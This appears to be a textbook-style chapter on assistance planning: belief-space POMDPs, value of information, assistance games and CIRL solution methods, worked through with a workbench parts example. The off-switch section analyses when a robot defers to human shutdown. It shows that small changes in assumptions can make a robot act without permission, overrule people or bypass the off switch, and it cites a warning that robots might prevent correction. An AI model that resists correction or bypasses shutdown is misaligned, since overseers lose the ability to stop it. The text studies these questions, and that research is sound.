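Computing the average reward function first and then averaging over what the human is likely to do can give a very different answer. Suppose the person at the bench is about to pick up a part, and the robot can either get ready to fasten whichever part they choose or fetch the tray. Fastening the part they need earns 10, fastening the other earns −10, and fetching the tray earns 6. The person knows which part they need and always picks it up, so fastening earns 10 whichever part that is, and its expected reward is 10.

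A robot that averages the reward first calculates an average of 2 for fastening part A and −2 for fastening part B, as in the original table. It expects the person to pick up A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so it values fastening at $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 0.4$ and fetches the tray. It wrongly treats the person's choice as unrelated to what they need, as if the person knew no more than the robot.

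In a longer task, the human's actions also affect which states come next. The same robot policy then leads to different states under different reward hypotheses, so the first step of the proof no longer works. If the person has walked to the shelf that holds only part A, a probability of 0.6 for A is out of date, and a plan made beforehand should have allowed for what the robot would learn from that movement.

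## Planning when the belief will change

A plan can allow for future learning if it gives a value to every belief the robot might come to hold, as well as to every state of the world. Suppose that the human follows a fixed policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)$, which depends on the state and on what they want but not on what the robot believes. (People who adapt to the robot's belief turn the problem back into a game.) The best return the robot can expect from state $s$ with belief $b$ then satisfies

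$$V(s,b) = \max_{a_R} \sum_\theta \sum_{a_H} b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta) \Big[ R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R)\, V(s',b') \Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from $b$ once the robot has seen $a_H$. An equation of this kind, which defines the value of a situation by the values of the situations that can follow it, is a *Bellman equation*.

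The maximum is outside both sums because the robot must choose $a_R$ before it sees $a_H$ and without knowing $\theta$. Inside the sums, $b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that $\theta$ is true and the human does $a_H$. Weighting by this joint probability preserves the connection between what people need and what they do, which gained 9.6 points for the robot that prepared to fasten a part. The first term in the brackets is the reward for the current step.

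The last term is the value of continuing after this step, and it is the only term that learning affects, through $b'$. After the step the robot will know $a_H$ and $s'$ but still not $\theta$, so for a given $a_H$ and $s'$, $V(s',b')$ is the same under every hypothesis. If the probability of each human action were the same under every hypothesis, $b'$ would equal $b$, and the robot could go back to planning with the average reward function.

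The robot can influence what it learns later by affecting $s'$. Asking a question, for example, is an ordinary action with a small negative reward, and it leads to a state in which the person's next action is an answer. Kaelbling and colleagues do not formally distinguish actions that gather information from actions that get work done.

Planning over beliefs can seem strange because the robot seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. This would be a problem if the robot could choose what to believe, but it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the human model is correct, the probability of each hypothesis after an observation is on average what it was before. For example, a robot that gives part A a probability of 0.6 should expect that probability to still be 0.6, on average, after it asks a question.

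### A question at the workbench

In the parts task, the robot gives part A a probability of 0.6, and its best delivery is the tray, which earns 6. Now the robot may also ask the person once which part they need before it has to deliver. Asking subtracts 1 from its reward because it interrupts the person.

If the answer is always correct, the robot will bring the right part and earn 10, so asking is worth $10 - 1 = 9$.

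Suppose instead that the workshop is noisy and the robot hears the right answer 90% of the time, whichever part the person needs. It can hear "A" from a person who wants A, or by mistake from a person who wants B:

$$P(\text{hears A}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58, \qquad b'(A) = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 0.931 .$$

Bringing part A then has an expected reward of $20 \times 0.931 - 10 \approx 8.62$, which beats the tray. If the robot hears "B", the same steps give

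$$P(\text{hears B}) = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42, \qquad b'(B) = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 0.857 ,$$

and bringing part B has an expected reward of about 7.14. Averaging over the two answers and subtracting the cost, the robot gets

$$0.58 \times 8.62 + 0.42 \times 7.14 - 1 = 7 .$$

This is more than 6, so it should ask.

With an answer that is right 80% of the time, the robot hears "A" with probability $0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56$, and its belief in A rises to $0.48/0.56 \approx 0.857$. It brings part A and expects 7.14. It hears "B" with probability $0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44$, and its belief in B rises only to $0.32/0.44 \approx 0.727$. Bringing part B would now earn 4.55 on average, so the robot falls back on the tray. The total is

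$$0.56 \times 7.14 + 0.44 \times 6 - 1 = 5.64 ,$$

and the robot should bring the tray without asking.

The *value of information* is how much the expected reward rises if the robot can observe something before it chooses. It is 4 for the perfect answer, 2 for the 90% answer and 0.64 for the 80% answer, before subtracting the 1 unit of reward lost by asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the answer is right more than about 84% of the time. Below about 73%, the answer still changes the belief but has no value, because the robot would bring the tray whatever it heard.

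Letting the robot repeat the question improves both plans if errors in the answers are independent. When answers are 90% accurate, the robot should accept an "A" but ask again after a "B", which raises the expected reward from 7 to 7.43. When answers are 80% accurate, repeating the question raises the expected reward from 5.64 to 5.92, still slightly less than the tray's. But someone who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, in which case a second answer helps much less.

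### Conditional plans and their values

"Ask, then bring whichever part they name" is a *conditional plan*: a first action, followed by a further plan for each thing the robot might observe. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such plans as trees. The expected reward of a conditional plan under one particular hypothesis is just a number. The list of these numbers, one for each hypothesis, is the plan's *α-vector*. With 90% answers, some of the vectors in the parts task are:

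| Plan | If the person wants A | If the person wants B | At a belief of 0.6 in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring part A | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Bring part B | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Bring the tray | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then bring the part they name | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ask, then bring part A if they say A, otherwise the tray | 8.6 | 3.4 | 6.52 |
| Ask, then bring part B if they say B, otherwise the tray | 3.4 | 8.6 | 5.48 |

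To get the last column, the robot multiplies each entry of the vector by the probability of its hypothesis and adds up:

$$V(s,b) = \max_i \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \alpha_i(\theta).$$

It needs a separate set of vectors for each visible state, but each vector has only as many entries as there are reward hypotheses.

Plotted against the belief in A, the value of each plan is a straight line, and the value function is the highest of these lines at each belief. Between beliefs of about 0.31 and 0.69, the robot should ask and follow the answer. Between 0.69 and about 0.91, it should ask, then bring part A if the answer is "A" and the tray if the answer is "B". Above 0.91, it should bring part A without asking. Below 0.31, the same plans apply with A and B exchanged. Bringing the tray straight away is never the best plan here, because asking and following the answer earns 7 under both hypotheses,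 so the robot should bring the tray only after a surprising answer.

The upper edge of a set of straight lines is *convex*, meaning it never rises above the line joining two of its points. So the value of an average of several beliefs is never more than the average of their values. An observation splits the present belief into several possible later beliefs whose average is the present one, so an observation that carries no penalty can't lower the expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the robot can fit its actions to the situation better when its belief is near the ends of the range than when it is in the middle.

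A particular answer can still lower the reward a robot expects. A robot with a belief of 0.9 in A expects a reward of 8 from bringing part A. If it then hears "B" from a source that is right 90% of the time, its belief in A drops to 0.5, and its best option is the tray, for a reward of 6. But without the answer, it would have brought part A and earned 0 on average in those same cases.

### Why exact solution is intractable

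If the robot may ask once, the parts task has only 12 conditional plans. In three, the robot delivers without asking, and in the other nine, it asks and then chooses a delivery for each of the two possible answers. Only five of the 12 are best for some belief. Longer tasks can have too many plans to list. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans.

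A planner can discard plans that are not best for any belief and build longer plans only from the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues report that this usually removes most plans. In the worst case, however, each additional step raises the number of plans to the power of the number of observations and multiplies the result by the number of actions. Smith and Simmons (2005), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, write that exact algorithms have not scaled to larger problems despite clever ways of discarding plans.

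Fern and colleagues proved that planning to help someone is, in the worst case, no easier than solving POMDPs in general, even though the only hidden quantity is a goal that never changes. Deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No one knows a fast general method for such problems. The result holds even if each action has only one possible outcome, a restriction that makes the same question easier for ordinary POMDPs. The assistant's problem stays hard because the human's unpredictable choices can replace the chance events that the restriction removes.

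The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. The human and the assistant take turns setting the variables, the human by tossing a coin and the assistant by choice. The human's hidden goal is one of the conditions, picked at random, and the reward is 1 if that condition holds at the end. The assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 only if it can satisfy every condition however the coins fall, and deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete.

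In this construction, the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, where a person's first few moves often reveal a lot. The theorem therefore rules out a fast method that works for every assistance problem, but a fast method could still work well for people walking to shelves or opening folders.

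Smith and Simmons use a method that computes vectors only for a sample of beliefs. It finds a best vector at each one and relies on that vector being good for nearby beliefs too. The sample size grows exponentially with the number of hidden possibilities if the sample must cover the beliefs evenly, and with sequence length if it must follow every possible sequence of actions and observations. Discounting helps because errors at beliefs the robot can reach only much later have little effect on its present choice. Their program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value function and stops when the two are close enough at the starting belief, which guarantees a plan whose value is within a chosen distance of the best. An improved version ran more than a hundred times faster on some problems.

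These methods still struggle when more than a person's goal is hidden. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that can remind a user of something they saw earlier. To choose a useful reminder, the assistant needs a belief about what the user remembers, and the number of possibilities can grow with every step.

### Reasons to ask, to wait and to keep options open

A robot that plans for a point estimate has no reason to ask a question. If it takes A as certain, it expects a reward of 10 for bringing part A at once but only 9 if it asks first, because asking subtracts 1 and it already expects to hear "A". A robot that plans with the average reward function has no reason to ask either. It plans to bring the tray whatever the answer, so it values asking at $6 - 1 = 5$, compared with 6 for bringing the tray at once. Both robots may still update their beliefs and replan after every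 observation, but they never choose an action in order to learn.

They also have no reason to wait. Suppose the robot at the bench can watch the person take further steps, each as informative as the first. Another step to the left would raise its belief in A from 0.6 to 0.69, and a step to the right would lower it to 0.5. It would bring the tray in either case, so watching one more step is worth nothing. But three steps to the left would raise the belief to 0.835 and make part A the better delivery. This happens about 16% of the time and improves the delivery by 0.70, so watching three steps is worth about 0.11. If each step of delay reduces the reward by more than that, the robot should not wait. A planner that looks only one observation ahead will assign no value to watching, even when delay carries no penalty.

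Sometimes the robot can't make information arrive sooner, but it can prepare for it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies a robot that gets no evidence about $\theta$ until the human reveals it completely, at a random time that the robot can't influence. One example is a driver without a passenger, who should wait near many likely customers.

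In their simplest case, the human reveals $\theta$ with the same probability $p$ at every step. Let $W(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$ while the robot is still waiting, and let $V^*_\theta(s)$ be the value of that state for a robot that knows $\theta$. Then

$$W(s) = p \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, V^*_\theta(s) + (1-p)\Big[ \bar R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') \Big].$$

With probability $p$, the robot learns $\theta$ now and acts optimally from $s$. Otherwise it earns the average reward $\bar R(s)$ and moves to the next state without learning $\theta$. This is an ordinary MDP with reward $(1-p)\bar R(s) + p \sum_\theta b(\theta) V^*_\theta(s)$ and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, so a planner can solve it efficiently. The state doesn't need to include the belief, because the belief stays fixed until the robot learns $\theta$.

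Suppose a robot is waiting for an order, which will be for part A with probability 0.6 and for part B otherwise. If it is at the shelf for part A when the order comes, it earns 10 for an order of A but only 2 for B, because of the long walk to the other shelf. If it is halfway between the shelves, it earns 8 for either. Waiting at the shelf for part A also lets it tidy that shelf, which earns 0.5 for each step without an order. When the order comes, the robot earns an average of 6.8 at the shelf and 8 at the halfway point. If $p$ is the chance that the order comes in a given step, the robot should wait halfway when $8p$ is more than $6.8p + 0.5(1-p)$, which is true when $p$ is above about 0.29. A robot that plans for A alone always waits at the shelf, and so does a robot that maximizes the average reward as if no order would ever come.

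Turner and colleagues use this model to explain why a robot should avoid side effects. A robot that pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out gives up every later goal that needs the crate somewhere else. They also warn against valuing options without limit. A robot might keep its options open by preventing people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach. In their equations, neither behaviour would delay the moment when the human reveals $\theta$, so a designer who expects such behaviour needs a different model.

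### Assistance compared with reward learning

Many systems first collect information about what people want, then fix a reward function and optimize it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued for a single policy that both learns and acts. According to the summary of their argument by Garber, Subramani and colleagues in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), such a policy can produce teaching and active learning without a designer having to build them in.

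The parts task shows one reason to combine learning and acting in a single policy. A separate learning phase needs a rule for when to stop, such as "ask until you are 95% sure", but how much certainty the robot needs depends on what it can do next. If the reward for the tray were 9.5 instead of 6, even a perfect answer would not add enough reward to justify asking. A robot with a single policy can also work while it learns. If both parts need the same screws, it can fetch the screws before it finds out which part the person wants.

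Laidlaw and colleagues similarly criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains assistants on people's judgements of their responses, for giving an assistant little reason to ask clarifying questions or hedge when it is unsure of the user's goal. They also point out that an autocomplete tool tries to predict the user's next action, while a good partner would often do something that complements it.

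*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) tests an assistant that recommends decisions to a simulated user while it is still uncertain about the user's reward function. The assistant did significantly better than systems that first elicited a reward function and then made all the decisions themselves. Those systems differ from the assistant both in when they plan and in who makes the decisions, so part of the assistant's advantage may come from the user's ability to turn down bad advice. An assistant that also inferred the user's biases did better than one that ignored them.

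### Letting a person switch the robot off

A person who can stop the robot is also a source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action, whose reward $U$ the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once without oversight, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the action and wait, letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

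Suppose that $U$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, as it is for bringing part A. Acting at once has an expected reward of 2, and switching off earns 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −10. Waiting therefore has an expected reward of

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6 ,$$

and the robot should leave the decision to the human.

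The argument works for any belief about $U$. A human who decides correctly turns $U$ into $\max(U,0)$, which is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

and waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ might be positive and might be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value. In effect, the human's decision gives the robot the sign of $U$ before it does anything.

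A robot with a point estimate of $U$ gains nothing by waiting. If it is certain that $U = 10$, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits for a perfectly rational human. If there is any chance that the human will stop it by mistake, it prefers to act. The benefit of waiting also depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about $U$. If a random fault switched the robot off half the time, regardless of $U$, waiting would earn 1 on average and acting would still earn 2.

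Real people sometimes press the wrong button. If the human decides correctly with probability $q$, waiting has an expected reward of $0.6 \times 10q - 0.4 \times 10(1-q) = 10q - 4$, which is better than acting only if $q$ is above 0.6. Because the gain and the loss are equal in size, the human has to be right more often than the robot's best guess. A robot that is 95% sure should overrule a person who is right 90% of the time, so its reason to defer can disappear as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes desirable, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool.

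The result also assumes that the game happens once, that the human is rational, and that consulting the human carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, find that minor changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction. In the example, at a belief of 0.6, waiting is worth 4 points more than acting, so the robot will wait unless the penalty for consulting the human is more than 4 points. At a belief of 0.95, waiting is worth only half a point more, so a penalty of 1 point is enough to make the robot act without permission.

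The human must also know everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly rational human does not. A person wants to delete some files, and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these rewards:

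| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. They should stop it on version 1.0, where the average reward is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is 2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once, which earns an average of 1, and waits only when the code is modern. The person then stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, which earns an average of 2.5 on modern code. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though it shares the person's reward function and the person makes no mistakes.

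Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the person if the person knows everything the assistant knows. In intermediate cases, giving the person more information or giving the assistant less information can make the best assistant defer less often.

### Proposals that take effort to judge

Assistants that write code or edit documents usually wait for approval, but reading a large change takes effort, and a person may reject a good one because they can't tell that it is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build this into the human model. The probability that the person accepts a proposal is

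$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)} .$$

$\Delta V$ is how much the proposal would improve things for the person, and $d$ is how far it is from what they have now. The function $g$ turns distance into difficulty, $\rho$ is how strongly difficulty puts this person off, and $\kappa$ is how sharply they respond. If $\rho$ is zero, the model reduces to the Boltzmann model with two options. The assistant has a belief over $\rho$ and $\kappa$ as well as over what the person wants, because a rejection may mean that the proposal was bad or too hard to check.

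A proposal is more likely to be accepted than rejected if $\Delta V$ is greater than $\rho\,g(d)$. The answer is hardest to predict at the boundary, where the two are equal. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on $g$ and $\Delta V$, the proposal that is most informative about $\rho$ lies beyond this boundary. A more distant proposal makes the answer depend more on $\rho$, and at first this outweighs the growing certainty of a rejection. In their example, $\Delta V = d$, $g(d) = d^2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$. The boundary is at a distance of 2, and the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the person accepts only about 17% of the time. An assistant that tries only to get its proposals accepted will therefore avoid the ones that would teach it most about what the person can judge.

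Their planner looks two proposals ahead and works out what it would believe after each possible response. They tested it on simulated users. In one task, a short corridor led to four branches, and the user wanted to reach the end of one of them within five proposals. When distant proposals were hard to judge, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs. A planner that had the same kind of belief but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and a planner that knew the user's true parameters succeeded in 99%. When distant proposals were easier to judge, looking two proposals ahead worked no better than looking one ahead, and sometimes slightly worse.

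A second task tested the value of planning for a changing belief more directly. The assistant could make two proposals to bring the user to whichever of two goals the user preferred. It could propose a goal straight away, or first propose a halfway point, which the user would probably accept only if it lay on the way to their preferred goal. The full planner always started with a halfway point and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a planner that also looked two steps ahead but kept its belief fixed within the plan. That planner never proposed a halfway point and succeeded in 55.5% of runs, about the same as a planner that looked one step ahead. Looking further ahead helped only when the planner also accounted for how the user's first answer would change its second proposal.

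The full planner improved reward much less than it improved success. The user's final position was worth 4.73 on average with the full planner and 4.54 with the fixed belief. The preferred goal was worth 5 and the other goal 4, so a wrong guess lowered the reward by only one point. The simulated users also followed exactly the response model used in the planner. Real reviewers may find a proposal hard for reasons that have little to do with distance, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that for code the difficulty may depend on how its parts rely on one another. Their planner must also check every pair of proposals, with every possible response to each, against every listed combination of user parameters, which is practical only for small problems.

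## Planning with a human who plans too

So far, the person at the workbench has moved as if no robot were there, stepping left with probability 0.6 if they want part A and 0.4 if they want part B. If the person knows that the robot will choose a delivery after seeing this one step, they should always step left for A and right for B. The robot could then bring the correct part and earn 10 instead of the tray's 6.

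The deliberate step works only if the robot expects it. A robot that still uses 0.6 and 0.4 treats it as weak evidence and fetches the tray anyway. A *literal robot* like this one reads human actions as if the human worked alone. A *pragmatic robot* expects the human to choose some actions in order to inform it. Papers on the subject call a human who does this *pedagogic*, or teaching.

When the human teaches, a designer can no longer fix the human model in advance. What a step to the left means depends on how the person chooses steps, which depends on how the person expects the robot to interpret them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) point out in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that this could go on forever. The robot has a belief about the goal, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on.

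### The assistance game

An assistance game has the same states $S$, action sets $A_H$ and $A_R$, reward hypotheses $\Theta$ and order of events as the POMDP described earlier. The difference is that the human's policy is now part of the solution. The human may choose actions using $\theta$ and everything that has happened so far, while the robot may use only what has happened so far. Each pair of policies has one value for both players,

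$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_H^t, a_R^t; \theta)\right],$$

where the average covers the starting state, the hypothesis and everything left to chance. Nothing in this formula rewards teaching or learning. Both partners do these things only when they lead to more reward later.

A *best response* is a policy that maximizes $J$ when the partner's policy is fixed. In an optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other, but two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who presses a blue or red button to ask a robot for a blue or red object. The natural convention is to press the button that matches the object. But if the robot takes the blue button as a request for the red object, the person should press blue to get red, and the robot is then right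 to interpret it that way. Both conventions work, but if the person uses one and the robot uses the other, the person gets the wrong object every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this difficulty aside. Their optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and robot could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned $\theta$.

### One coordinator in place of two players

Finding the best plan for several agents with different information generally means solving a decentralized POMDP. This problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. An assistance game is easier because its two players know almost the same things.

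The method comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces it with an example in which two controllers both see one shared signal and each sees one private signal. Every signal and action has two possible values. A strategy gives an action for each of the four combinations of signals a controller might see, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. A hypothetical coordinator who sees only the shared signal could instead tell each controller what to do for each value of its private signal. Each controller has four possible instructions, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal and 32 in all. No real coordinator is needed, because both controllers can work out the instructions themselves.

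In an assistance game, both players see the states and each other's actions. The human's only private information is $\theta$, and the robot has none. At each step, the coordinator therefore picks an action $a_R$ for the robot and a *decision rule* $\delta$ for the human, which assigns an action to each hypothesis about $\theta$. In a cooking task, for example, the rule might be to prepare bread if the person wants a sandwich and tomatoes if the person wants soup.

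The coordinator doesn't know $\theta$ either, but it learns from watching the human carry out the rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a_H].$$

The robot does the usual Bayesian update, with a human model that gives probability 1 to the prescribed action. If the rule at the workbench is "left for A, right for B", one step to the left raises the robot's belief in A from 0.5 to 1. If the rule is "left for both", the belief stays at 0.5 after the same step.

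Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, plus $\theta$ for the human, so the agents avoid an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. The human can compute the robot's belief exactly because the human has seen everything the robot has seen and knows the agreed rule.

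The price is a much larger set of actions. The coordinator chooses among

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

joint actions at every step. If human and robot each have three actions, two hypotheses give $3^2 \times 3 = 27$ joint actions, and six hypotheses give 2,187. With ten actions each and ten hypotheses, there are 100 billion.

### A Bellman update without the decision rules

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a planner can skip nearly all of these rules. The human knows $\theta$, so once the planner has fixed what the robot will do after each human action, it can compute what a rational human would choose.

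Let $\sigma = (a_R, v)$ be a conditional plan for the robot, where $a_R$ is its action now and $v(a_H)$ is the plan it will follow after seeing the human do $a_H$. If $\theta$ is true, the human's action is worth

$$Q_H(s,\theta,a_H,\sigma) = R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R)\, \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta).$$

The last factor is the α-vector of the robot's next plan, which value iteration has already computed because it works backwards from the end of the task. A coordinator who held this plan fixed would look for the rule $\delta$ that maximizes the average of $Q_H$ over the belief. But each term of that average depends on only one entry of the rule, so

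$$\max_\delta \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H(s,\theta,\delta(\theta),\sigma) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a_H} Q_H(s,\theta,a_H,\sigma).$$

The planner can find the best action for each hypothesis separately. With six hypotheses and three human actions, that means 18 values to compute instead of 729 rules to compare. The modified Bellman update stores the results in the new plan's own α-vector:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = \max_{a_H} Q_H(s,\theta,a_H,\sigma).$$

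The planner now chooses only among the robot's $|A_R|$ actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

They timed exact value iteration with both updates on a cooking task. At each step, human and robot can each prepare one unit of any ingredient or nothing. They earn 1 if they complete the recipe the human has in mind, and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients, the results were:

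| Recipes | Joint actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

At three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster, although it removes only a factor of 27 from each step. The difference probably compounds because extra plans from one step are used to build plans in the next. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

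The modified update also helps approximate planners. Malik and colleagues tested a method that computes vectors only for a sample of beliefs, giving it an hour to plan with five ingredients. It found a plan with a value of zero using the standard update, but reached the maximum of 0.9025 using the modified one. With the modified update, it also reached the maximum for six and seven ingredients.

Real people don't always pick the best action, so Malik and colleagues also replace the maximum with an average over what the human might do:

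$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H\big(a_H \mid Q_H\big)\, Q_H(s,\theta,a_H,\sigma).$$

Here $\pi_H$ can be the Boltzmann model or any other model that depends on the Q-values. These Q-values account for the robot's later reactions, so the modeled human teaches the robot but makes mistakes.

However, the optimality proof relies on the maximum, so it doesn't carry over automatically. Suppose the human has two actions, worth 10 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The average reward is 9.93. If a better follow-up by the robot raises the worse action from 0 to 5, the human chooses that action more often, and the average falls to 9.62. A planner that always discards the follow-up that looks worse may therefore discard the one that gives the higher average.

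### Waiting as a signal

In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need, and watches what the human does.

A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty picks at random among the ingredients that suit the recipe: meat, bread or tomatoes for soup, and meat or bread for a sandwich. If a literal robot starts with even odds on the two recipes and sees the human pick bread or meat, its odds of sandwich to soup become 1/2 to 1/3, so it gives the sandwich a probability of 0.6. A human who wants soup therefore misleads the robot two times out of three, and the team sometimes fails to complete the meal.

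In the optimal pair, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone working alone would have no reason to wait, but here the robot infers from the pause that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have made tomatoes. Making bread would also indicate a sandwich if people who wanted soup always started with tomatoes. Waiting is safer when the robot might take bread as a step towards either meal.

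With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always prepared the right recipe. A literal robot paired with a human who acted as if alone failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then fixed the number of recipes at four and made some of the simulated humans unreliable. Teams with a teaching human succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether or not the human made mistakes. Teams whose human didn't teach succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was rational and about 40% if not.

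Fisac and colleagues had earlier obtained similar figures in a kitchen where the food also needs chopping, toasting or puréeing. Their method rounds beliefs to a grid and solves for the human's choices and the robot's interpretation together, one step at a time from the end. With four recipes, the success rates were:

| Human's reliability | Literal robot, human who doesn't teach | Pragmatic robot, human who teaches |
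|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both columns change the human and the robot at once, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from better interpretation. A smaller example from the same paper separates the two changes. A person wants soup, but the robot's belief favours salad. At the second turn, the person waits instead of chopping spinach, which only the salad needs. The person acts the same with either robot, but only the pragmatic robot takes the wait as evidence for soup and finishes the right dish.

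All of these humans were simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 participants cooked with two virtual robots, one literal and one pragmatic. Each task allowed only two steps, so participants had to make progress on the recipe and reveal it to the robot at the same time. They found encouraging signs that people do teach and that the pragmatic robot can make better use of that teaching, but they call the study "very preliminary".

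### Experts are not the best teachers

A robot that learns from demonstrations usually assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human teaching such a robot can sometimes get better results by demonstrating differently. Their proof uses the paperclip task, in which the human makes two items and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

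An expert who thinks only of the first two items makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above, and makes one of each only at exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this responds to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each. The human can now compare the totals:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{two staples, then 90 more:}\quad & 92(1-\theta)\\
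\text{one of each, then 50 of each:}\quad & 1 + 50 = 51\\
\text{two paperclips, then 90 more:}\quad & 92\,\theta
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle option, making one of each item, is best when 51 is at least as large as both $92(1-\theta)$ and $92\theta$, so for $\theta$ from 41/92 to 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ who chooses it loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on what the robot makes afterwards.

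The robot's responses are still the best when the human behaves this way, so neither partner has a reason to change. Teaching affects only the 11% of people whose preferences are nearly balanced, and raises their total by 2.5 on average. Across everyone, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Teaching in this game can also settle into a worse equilibrium, in which two staples means "make paperclips" and two paperclips means "make staples". A person who cares only about paperclips then ends up with 90 instead of 92. Both partners would prefer the natural convention, but neither can switch to it alone.

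The navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the same effect in a larger task. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the task. The robot infers a reward function from that path, and then starts from a random square and acts by itself. Rewards are weighted sums of 3 or 10 features of the squares. An exact best response would have been too expensive to compute, so the teaching human chose the path $\tau$ that maximized

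$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

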